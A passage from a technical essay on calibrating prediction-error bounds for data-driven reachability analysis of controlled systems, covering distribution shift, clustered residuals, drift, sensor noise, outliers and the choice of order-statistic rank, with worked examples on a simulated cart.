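where ΔM is the difference between the true matrix and the fitted one. The controller has no effect on the first term. It affects the second only through ΔM, so a nearly correct model has nearly the same residuals under any controller. The errors over several steps, which the experiment used, split in the same way. If the model part of the scaled error never exceeds ρ, raising the threshold by 2ρ makes the guarantee valid for every controller that keeps to the permitted inputs. One ρ is for model error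 that may have made the calibration scores too small, and the other is for model error that may make new scores larger. The engineer has to supply ρ, and Huang and colleagues leave a data-driven bound on the model error to future work.

This is encouraging for using w, which also bounds prediction errors, but it depends on the model being nearly right wherever the new controller takes the system. The error of a linear model of a linear system is itself linear, so it cannot change abruptly between the middle of the box and its corners, as a neural network's error can. Huang and colleagues also tested a nonlinear system, with a separate linear approximation at each step, but it had no inputs and its test runs came from the same source as the data.

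In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) trained a neural model of a simulated car on two bands of positions, then gave the car a task in the gap between them, where the true steering behaved differently. The prediction errors at first exceeded the calibrated bound, and fell back within it only as the controller collected transitions in the gap.

### What weighted and robust corrections need to know

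Weighted methods count some held-out residuals more than others. If deployment changes only how often each state and input occurs, and not how the system responds to them, the right weight for a transition is its likelihood ratio, the probability of that state and input in deployment divided by their probability in the held-out data. Where the held-out probability is zero, no weight can make up for the missing data. The ratio is also hard to calculate when there are many variables, which according to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) has limited the use of these methods in practice. That paper therefore makes the largest permitted ratio a setting of the controller, which limits how far the controller can depart from a policy already known to be safe.

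A limit on the likelihood ratio is useful for rare events. If no transition is more than β times as likely in deployment as in the held-out data, the exceedance rate can grow by at most a factor of β. For the cart, the certified 0.3% could rise to at most 0.6% with β = 2, but to as much as 5.3% with a total variation distance of 5%.

Srinivasan and colleagues weight calibration transitions by distance instead of likelihood. A transition gets less weight the further it is from the planned state and input, and the new transition gets a weight of 1 and an error of infinity. Suppose 1,000 calibration transitions are each far enough away to have a weight of 0.001. Together they weigh as much as the new one, so half the total weight is on an infinite error, and the method cannot give a finite bound with more than 50% coverage. This is sensible when there is no relevant data. To bound the remaining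 loss of coverage, they assume that the error distribution changes by at most a known amount per unit of distance. The car's task, set in a gap between separate training regions, shows how the bound can fail where the model has not seen the dynamics. In ten simulated runs of this task, the method had no failures, compared with one for a bound of fixed shape and two for a planner with no error bound. On a quadcopter, it succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 10 without a bound.

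Robust methods assume a limit τ on the shift and use a higher-ranked residual to compensate. For a total variation limit τ, target coverage c and L calibration scores, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, take the score of rank

(L + 1)(1 + 1/L)(c + τ), rounded up.

The held-out maximum already has the highest rank, L, so no higher-ranked error is available. With L = 1,000 and τ = 5%, the formula allows a target of at most 94.8%, and more calibration data cannot raise this limit above 95%. An engineer who needs 99% coverage has to show that τ is below 1%.

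Finding τ is the difficult part. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without access to the two densities. Hashemi and colleagues could check it in the 2024 experiments because they had 300,000 simulated runs from each distribution, but an engineer with that many deployment runs could calibrate on them directly.

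### Ten thousand transitions from twenty runs

Residuals close together in time tend to be similar, because the state changes little between steps and a gust or a patch of loose floor affects several steps in a row. Large residuals therefore come in clusters, so 10,000 transitions give fewer separate chances to observe one than 10,000 independent draws would.

The extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, explain that for many stationary sequences with marginal distribution F, the maximum of n values satisfies

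P(maximum ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(nθ)

when u is high. The maximum behaves like that of nθ independent values, and 1/θ is the average number of exceedances in a cluster. An engineer can therefore put Nθ in place of N in the coverage formula.

| Residual sizes | θ | Effective size of 10,000 transitions | Exceedance rate certified at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Each the largest of three neighbouring independent shocks | 1/3 | 3,333 | 0.09% |
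| Each residual 0.9 times the last plus a new shock, tail falling as 1/size² | 0.19 | 1,900 | 0.16% |

If the shocks in the last row were Gaussian, θ would be 1, however strong the correlation. This result applies to extremely high levels, and *On the estimation of the extremal index based on scaling and resampling* (2010) warns that data with θ close to 1 can still be strongly dependent.

To estimate θ, an engineer can pick a high threshold, split the recording into blocks, and divide the number of blocks with an exceedance by the total number of exceedances. If 60 exceedances fall in 20 blocks, θ is about 1/3. *A Sliding Blocks Estimator for the Extremal Index* (Robert, Segers and Ferro, 2008) compares separate blocks with overlapping ones.

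Ignoring clustering overstates the coverage of w, because the distribution of errors is inferred from an observed maximum. In structural engineering, ignoring clustering is cautious. *The Extremal Index and the Maximum* (2015) starts from a known distribution of individual loads, and treating them as independent overestimates the largest. Clustering matters less for the average chance that a long run contains an exceedance. If the held-out data and the run have the same θ, that chance is mθ/(Nθ + mθ) = m/(N + m), the same as without clustering. But clustered exceedances are likely to occur close together, and if they have the same sign, they quickly use up the slack in the computed set.

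The extremal index requires a stationary sequence whose dependence fades with time. Short runs that all begin from rest are not stationary, and *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) notes that θ is then difficult to define. Dependence that lasts for a whole run is a worse problem. Suppose one run in 50 has a loose wheel that makes every residual 0.09 m. There is a 67% chance that none of 20 held-out runs has a loose wheel. If none does, treating their 10,000 transitions as independent would certify an exceedance rate of 0.03% when the true rate is 2%.

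The earlier remedy of scoring each run by its largest residual avoids these problems as long as the runs are independent. With 20 runs, however, the engineer can certify at 95% confidence only that at most 13.9% of runs have an exceedance. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 runs. The engineer should also assign each run entirely to the training set or the held-out set. If transitions from one run end up in both, many held-out transitions have near-copies in the training data, and their residuals are too small.

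### Validation data used twice

Many engineers stop training a network when its validation error stops falling and keep the version with the lowest error. If an engineer saves 200 versions during training and takes w from the same 1,000 validation transitions, the argument used earlier for twenty networks gives a bound of 0.83%, instead of 0.3%, on the probability that a new transition from the same distribution has an error above w.

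The bias is easiest to calculate when the engineer keeps the network with the smallest maximum held-out error. If twenty networks are equally good and their errors are independent, the smallest maximum has an average exceedance rate of 0.36%, compared with 0.1% for a network chosen in advance. The bias is normally smaller because real networks trained on the same data make similar errors, and engineers usually select by average error.

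Counting versions doesn't work if the engineer uses the validation results to decide what to train next, because the list of candidates then depends on the data. Using a third set of transitions only to compute w removes the problem. Hashemi and colleagues, in their quadcopter experiments, trained on 40,000 runs, used 2,000 more to tune the proportions of the error box, and calibrated on a further 10,000 or 20,000.

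If w is too large for the safety proof and the engineer retrains the network until w is small enough, the third set has become a validation set, and the final w must be computed on new data.

### A system that changes over time

Tyres wear and batteries age, so last month's residuals may be smaller than today's. Barber and colleagues give older data less weight. If v₁, …, v_N are weights between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, the average coverage of the held-out maximum is at least

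1 − (1 + Σ vᵢdᵢ)/(1 + Σ vᵢ).

The term dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole data sequence and its distribution after swapping transition i with the new transition. If the transitions are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of transition i and the new transition.

Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each transition, and N = 1,000. The formula guarantees 89.9% coverage with equal weights, and 97.0% if each transition has 0.99 times the weight of the next. In both cases w is the largest residual, so the unequal weights improve the guarantee without changing w. The engineer must know a limit on the rate of drift to get this better guarantee. After a sudden change, such as a new set of wheels, the old data may all be irrelevant.

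In a test on Australian electricity data, the unweighted method's coverage fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted method's coverage stayed close to the target.

Other methods adjust the bound during operation, raising it after the prediction error exceeds it and lowering it otherwise. They need no knowledge of the drift, but *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one recent method guarantees only the long-run average rate of exceedances. A drone's prediction error could exceed the bound throughout a windy afternoon, and the average rate for the year could still meet the target.

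### Collecting residuals where the proof needs them

For a fixed controller π, the containment proof uses residuals only at states x inside the computed sets, with the input π(x). An engineer can sample these residuals directly. For the stronger controller, the engineer would place the cart at positions across the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 m, including many near the ends, run the controller for one step from each position, and record the residual.

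If the largest new residual is 0.06 m, the interval grows to 0.6 m on each side, and the engineer has to test the added strips too. The process can stop when the interval computed from the latest maximum lies within the region already tested. On the track that slopes beyond 0.35 m, the first round of tests would produce residuals of 0.12 m. The interval would then level off at 1.2 m, past the ends of the track, so the recipe would correctly stop certifying long runs.

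Huang and colleagues ran something close to this test on a linear model in simulation, using corner starts and extreme inputs. Repeating their runs with a neural model would show whether its errors also depend so little on the controller. On hardware the test is harder, because a quadrotor is difficult to place at a chosen tilt, speed and rate of rotation, and the edges of the set may be close to an obstacle. An engineer can remove the obstacle for the test and start with the edges nearest to where it stood, because the safety verdict has the least room for error there.

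## Noise, outliers and sets that are too large

Most remedies for a held-out maximum w that is too small enlarge it with a safety factor, a Lipschitz term or a fitted endpoint. But w can also be larger than the disturbances that act on the system, because it includes sensor noise and any faulty readings. The reachability computation adds w at every step, so w can be too large to certify a safe controller even when it is too small for a proof.

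### How the maximum grows with more data

If the errors have a hard limit, w rises towards it as the number of held-out errors, N, grows. Gaussian errors have no limit, so w keeps growing with N. The chance of an error larger than s falls roughly as exp(−s²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. w lies near the value of s at which this chance is 1/N, which gives the usual approximation w ≈ σ√(2 ln N).

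The approximation is too high at realistic sample sizes. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) calculate that the largest of 10,000 signed Gaussian errors averages 3.85σ, whereas the approximation gives 4.29σ. They recommend against using it unless N is extremely large. The largest of N absolute errors is slightly higher than the largest of N signed errors, because it includes errors in both directions. It is about the same as the largest of 2N signed errors.

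The last column of the table below gives the corresponding result for the cart with the weaker controller (a = 1.1) and Gaussian residuals with σ = 0.0147 m. The largest of 1,000 such residuals is typically 0.05 m, the same value as before.

| Held-out transitions N | σ√(2 ln N) | Median of the largest size | Longest run certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.03σ | 2.70σ | 13 steps |
| 1,000 | 3.72σ | 3.39σ | 11 steps |
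| 10,000 | 4.29σ | 3.98σ | 10 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26σ | 4.96σ | 9 steps |

Because w grows with the amount of data, an engineer who collects ten thousand times more data can certify four fewer steps. The stronger controller passes for any w below 0.1 m, and with Gaussian errors it would typically take about 60 billion transitions for w to reach that limit. Growth is a much bigger problem when the probability of an error exceeding a given size falls as 1/size², because ten thousand times more data then makes w a hundred times larger.

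The larger w covers more prediction errors. At 95% confidence, the certified exceedance rate falls from 3% with 100 transitions to 0.0003% with a million. But an engineer who needs only 99% coverage gets a larger reachable set than the application requires.

### A worst case for unbounded noise

If the noise is Gaussian, the worst-case residual is infinite. Huang and colleagues point out in their paper on conformalized reachability that no bounded set then contains every noise value, and that the reachable states fill the whole state space after one step. No controller could then pass a safety check. Real noise has physical limits, but these may be far above anything in the data.

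"Worst case" then means the worst case among noise values below a chosen cut-off. *Bridging Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Statistical Estimation via Constrained Matrix Convex Generators* (2026) separates Gaussian noise from bounded noise and replaces the Gaussian part with a ball that contains it with a chosen probability. For six state variables and a probability of 99%, the ball's radius is 4.1σ. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (Modares, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cuts off each component separately, which gives a box of half-width 3.14σ for the same case.

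The reachable set is then sound for every noise sequence that stays within the cut-off. If each step independently has a 99% chance of staying within it, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 20 steps exceeds it. The held-out maximum is also a cut-off, but the engineer does not choose the probability that noise stays within it, which depends on how much data was available.

### What a measured residual contains

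Let m(t) be the model's error at the true state and input, and p(t) the process noise, meaning outside disturbances such as gusts. The true next state is f(x(t), u(t)) + m(t) + p(t). The sensor reports y(t) = x(t) + v(t), where v is measurement noise, and the engineer computes the residual from these readings. For the cart, with f(x, u) = 1.2x + u,

**measured residual = m(t) + p(t) + v(t+1) − 1.2·v(t).**

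Sensor noise affects the measured residual through both the current state and the next one. If the sensor is accurate to 0.01 m and m + p never exceeds 0.028 m, noise can add as much as 0.022 m, so the measured residual can reach 0.05 m.

Most of that 0.022 m does not move the cart, because sensor noise affects the true position only through the controller. The controller applies −0.3 times the reading, so the noise moves the cart by at most 0.003 m. The disturbance acting on the cart is therefore at most 0.031 m, and the stronger controller's interval should level off at 0.31 m instead of 0.50 m.

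Subtracting 0.022 m from w would still be wrong. A hard limit on the noise doesn't by itself justify a smaller bound, because the noise may have partly cancelled the disturbance in the transition with the largest residual. If the engineer knows only that the sensor is accurate to 0.01 m, a residual of 0.05 m could come from a disturbance anywhere between 0.028 m and 0.072 m.

Separate experiments can help measure the sensor noise and the disturbance. If the engineer clamps the cart in place, any variation in the readings is sensor noise. An undisturbed system would hardly move near the origin, so *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* takes the next state there, with no input applied, as the disturbance estimate. The error of this estimate is at most a Lipschitz constant times the starting distance from the origin. For a cart released within 1 mm of the middle,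 the error is at most 1.2 mm plus the error of the final reading.

Longer recordings can also help separate process noise from sensor noise, because only process noise carries forward from step to step. Conformant identification can use this difference. In the pendulum example of Lützow and colleagues, one uncertain quantity shifts the true angle and another affects only the measured angle. In their work on compositional models, they add further quantities for structural errors in the model. However, the split of the error among these quantities that gives the smallest reachable sets may not be the true one.

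Other methods require the user to supply noise bounds. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021) computes every linear model consistent with the data and a known noise bound. When the sensor is also noisy, the method needs a bound on the sensor noise multiplied by the system matrix, which is the 1.2·v(t) term in the cart's formula. Huang and colleagues left the method out of their measurement-noise experiment because that matrix is unknown.

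Their own method needs only a level ε that the sensor noise rarely exceeds. They enlarge the starting set by ε and every later set by ε again. For three noise distributions with the same variance, the required ε was 0.0020 for uniform noise, 0.0041 for Gaussian noise and 0.0078 for a heavier-tailed distribution. An engineer who knows the noise variance exactly could therefore still be wrong about ε by a factor of almost four.

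### One faulty reading

Suppose the cart's sensor glitches once in 1,000 transitions and reports a position 0.8 m too high. This produces two bad residuals, +0.8 m when the reading is the next state and −0.96 m when it is the current one. The maximum becomes about 0.96 m, and the stronger controller fails at the second step, when the half-width reaches 1.82 m. Modares and colleagues object to hard disturbance bounds in general because such bounds have to accommodate every outlier in the data.

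Although the cart never jumped, deleting both residuals is justified only if the deployed system also detects and ignores such false readings. Otherwise, if the deployed controller uses the same sensor, a false reading of +0.8 m makes it push the cart 0.24 m the wrong way, nearly five times the original w. The engineer can choose a detection rule before looking at the residuals and apply it to both the held-out data and the deployed system. The coverage guarantee then applies to transitions that the rule accepts.

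Deleting residuals because they are large invalidates the coverage statement, which concerns the largest of all N. If an engineer removes the five largest of 1,000 residuals, the reported maximum is actually the sixth largest. At 95% confidence, its exceedance rate may be as high as 1.05%, compared with 0.30% for the true maximum. If the engineer keeps deleting residuals until the controller passes, no coverage statement holds.

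The engineer can avoid this problem by limiting the number of deletions before seeing the data. If the limit is five, then whichever five residuals the engineer removes, the largest of the remaining 995 is at least as large as the sixth largest of the original 1,000. The 1.05% figure therefore holds for any five deletions.

### Choosing a lower rank in advance

The same reasoning gives a cleaner procedure, which is to use the k-th largest residual and fix k beforehand. As before, let s* be the level that a fraction ε of residuals exceed. The k-th largest is below s* exactly when fewer than k of the N residuals exceed s*. The number that do follows a binomial distribution, so for continuous errors the chance that coverage falls short of 1 − ε is

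**Σ (N choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), with i running from 0 to k − 1.**

With ε = 5%, the maximum of 59 samples gives 0.95^59 = 4.9%, just within the 5% allowed. Using the second largest error requires at least N = 93 samples, for which the two terms are 0.85% and 4.15%. Using the third largest requires at least 124, with terms of 0.17%, 1.13% and 3.65%.

*Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) examines these choices for nuclear safety calculations, where each sample is one run of a simulation code. The table gives the paper's average bounds for a standard Gaussian quantity, whose true 95th percentile is 1.645.

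| Rank used | Samples for 95% coverage at 95% confidence | Average bound | Excess over the true percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 59 | 2.313 | 41% |
| Second largest | 93 | 2.115 | 29% |
| Third largest | 124 | 2.034 | 24% |
| Fourth largest | 153 | 1.989 | 21% |
| Fifth largest | 181 | 1.954 | 19% |

One recommendation is to use the fourth largest of 153 values, since the gains beyond it are small. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) notes that choosing a lower-ranked value also makes the bound vary less from one sample to the next. For the cart, it makes the bound less sensitive to glitches. One faulty reading spoils two residuals, so the engineer needs to use the third largest or lower to keep a single glitch from setting the bound.

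The bound's rank must be a whole number, so some of the data is usually spent on more confidence than the target requires. With 92 samples, the second-largest error falls just short of 95% confidence, so the engineer has to use the largest, which gives 99.1%. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) criticises the classical limits for this reason, calling them frequently more extreme than necessary.

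Replacing the maximum with a lower-ranked error tightens the bound more when the errors have a heavier tail. With 1,000 transitions, the fifth largest error is enough for 99% coverage at 95% confidence. If the maximum is 0.05 m and the errors are Gaussian, the fifth largest is typically about 0.042 m, and the weaker controller passes for 12 steps instead of 11. If the tail falls as 1/size², the fifth largest is typically about 0.019 m, and the same controller passes for 19 steps.

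Part of that gain is illusory because exceedances become more common. The chance of an exceedance during a run stays within 5% for up to 52 steps with the maximum error as the bound, but for only 10 steps with the fifth largest. A 19-step certificate based on the fifth largest error therefore relies on slack in the reachable set to absorb an occasional exceedance.

Discarding samples weakens the guarantee more when the data determine several sizes at once. The scenario-optimisation formula that Dietrich and colleagues use then has a first factor above 1. For one overall scale the factor is 1, and the certified exceedance rate after discarding five of 1,000 samples is still 1.05%. For a box with six free half-widths the factor is 252, and the certified rate rises to more than 2.5%.

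### When the set is too large to verify anything

The rank is often a minor reason for a large reachable set. In the five-variable experiment by Huang and colleagues, adding a one-step error set at every step made the final volume 11 times larger than calibrating on accumulated errors did. By comparison, with 100 calibration runs, the second-largest score, which gives 95% confidence, produced sets 27% larger by volume than the fifth-largest score did, which guarantees coverage only on average. The difference between the two guarantees fell to 6% with 1,000 runs and 3% with 5,000.

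They also compared their sets with those from the 2021 method that covers every model consistent with the data, giving that method the true noise bound. When the noise moved all five variables together, its sets had 2.6 times the volume of theirs. When the noise was independent in each variable, its sets had 47 million times the volume, or about 34 times the width in each direction. The volume grew by a factor of 3.1 million between the first step and the fifth, because the uncertain model multiplied an already enlarged set at each step. Increasing the data from 30 to 200 trajectories reduced the final volume by only 16%.

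Those larger sets are sound for every noise sequence within the bound, whereas the calibrated sets may miss 5% of runs. But a set 34 times too wide will touch almost any obstacle, so verification would reject almost every controller and be little help in choosing between them.

Shi and Jones measured the loss of control performance in a simulation with an exact model and known noise limits. A controller that never violated its state constraints had an objective value (lower is better) 12.5 times that of a standard controller that ignored them. Allowing violations 20% of the time reduced the ratio to 1.7. That trade-off is worthwhile for controlling room temperature, one of their examples, but not for avoiding collisions.

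I think a set that is too small is the more serious failure, because it can lead to a controller being certified as safe when it will crash. A set that is too large reduces performance or leaves a safe controller uncertified. But if every computation done honestly is inconclusive, engineers are likely to deploy the controller without one, so a set that is too large can also become a safety problem.

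### Comparing ranks on fresh data

The choice between ranks should depend on how much smaller the reachable set becomes and how much coverage is lost. Huang and colleagues measured both for whole-run scores. They repeated the calibration 1,000 times with 100 runs each and tested every threshold on a million new trajectories. With the second-largest score, coverage fell below 95% in 3.7% of repeats, compared with 44.2% for the fifth-largest. Using the fifth-largest score reduced the volume by about a fifth.

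An engineer could compute reachable sets using the largest, second-largest, fifth-largest and tenth-largest residuals in turn as the disturbance bound, and record each set's volume and the longest run that can be certified with it. The length of the certified run matters more, because a set can shrink in directions where there is no obstacle. The engineer could then use new closed-loop runs to measure how often residuals exceed each bound and how often the state leaves each set. About 3,000 independent transitions would be enough to distinguish between exceedance rates of 0.3% and 1%, which would produce about 9 and 30 exceedances.

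If the bound from the fifth-largest error certifies only one more step than the bound from the maximum, as for the cart with Gaussian errors, the engineer should keep the maximum. If it certifies many more steps and new runs leave its reachable set no more often, the fifth-largest error is the better choice. The engineer should then compute the final bound from the fifth-largest error in new calibration data.
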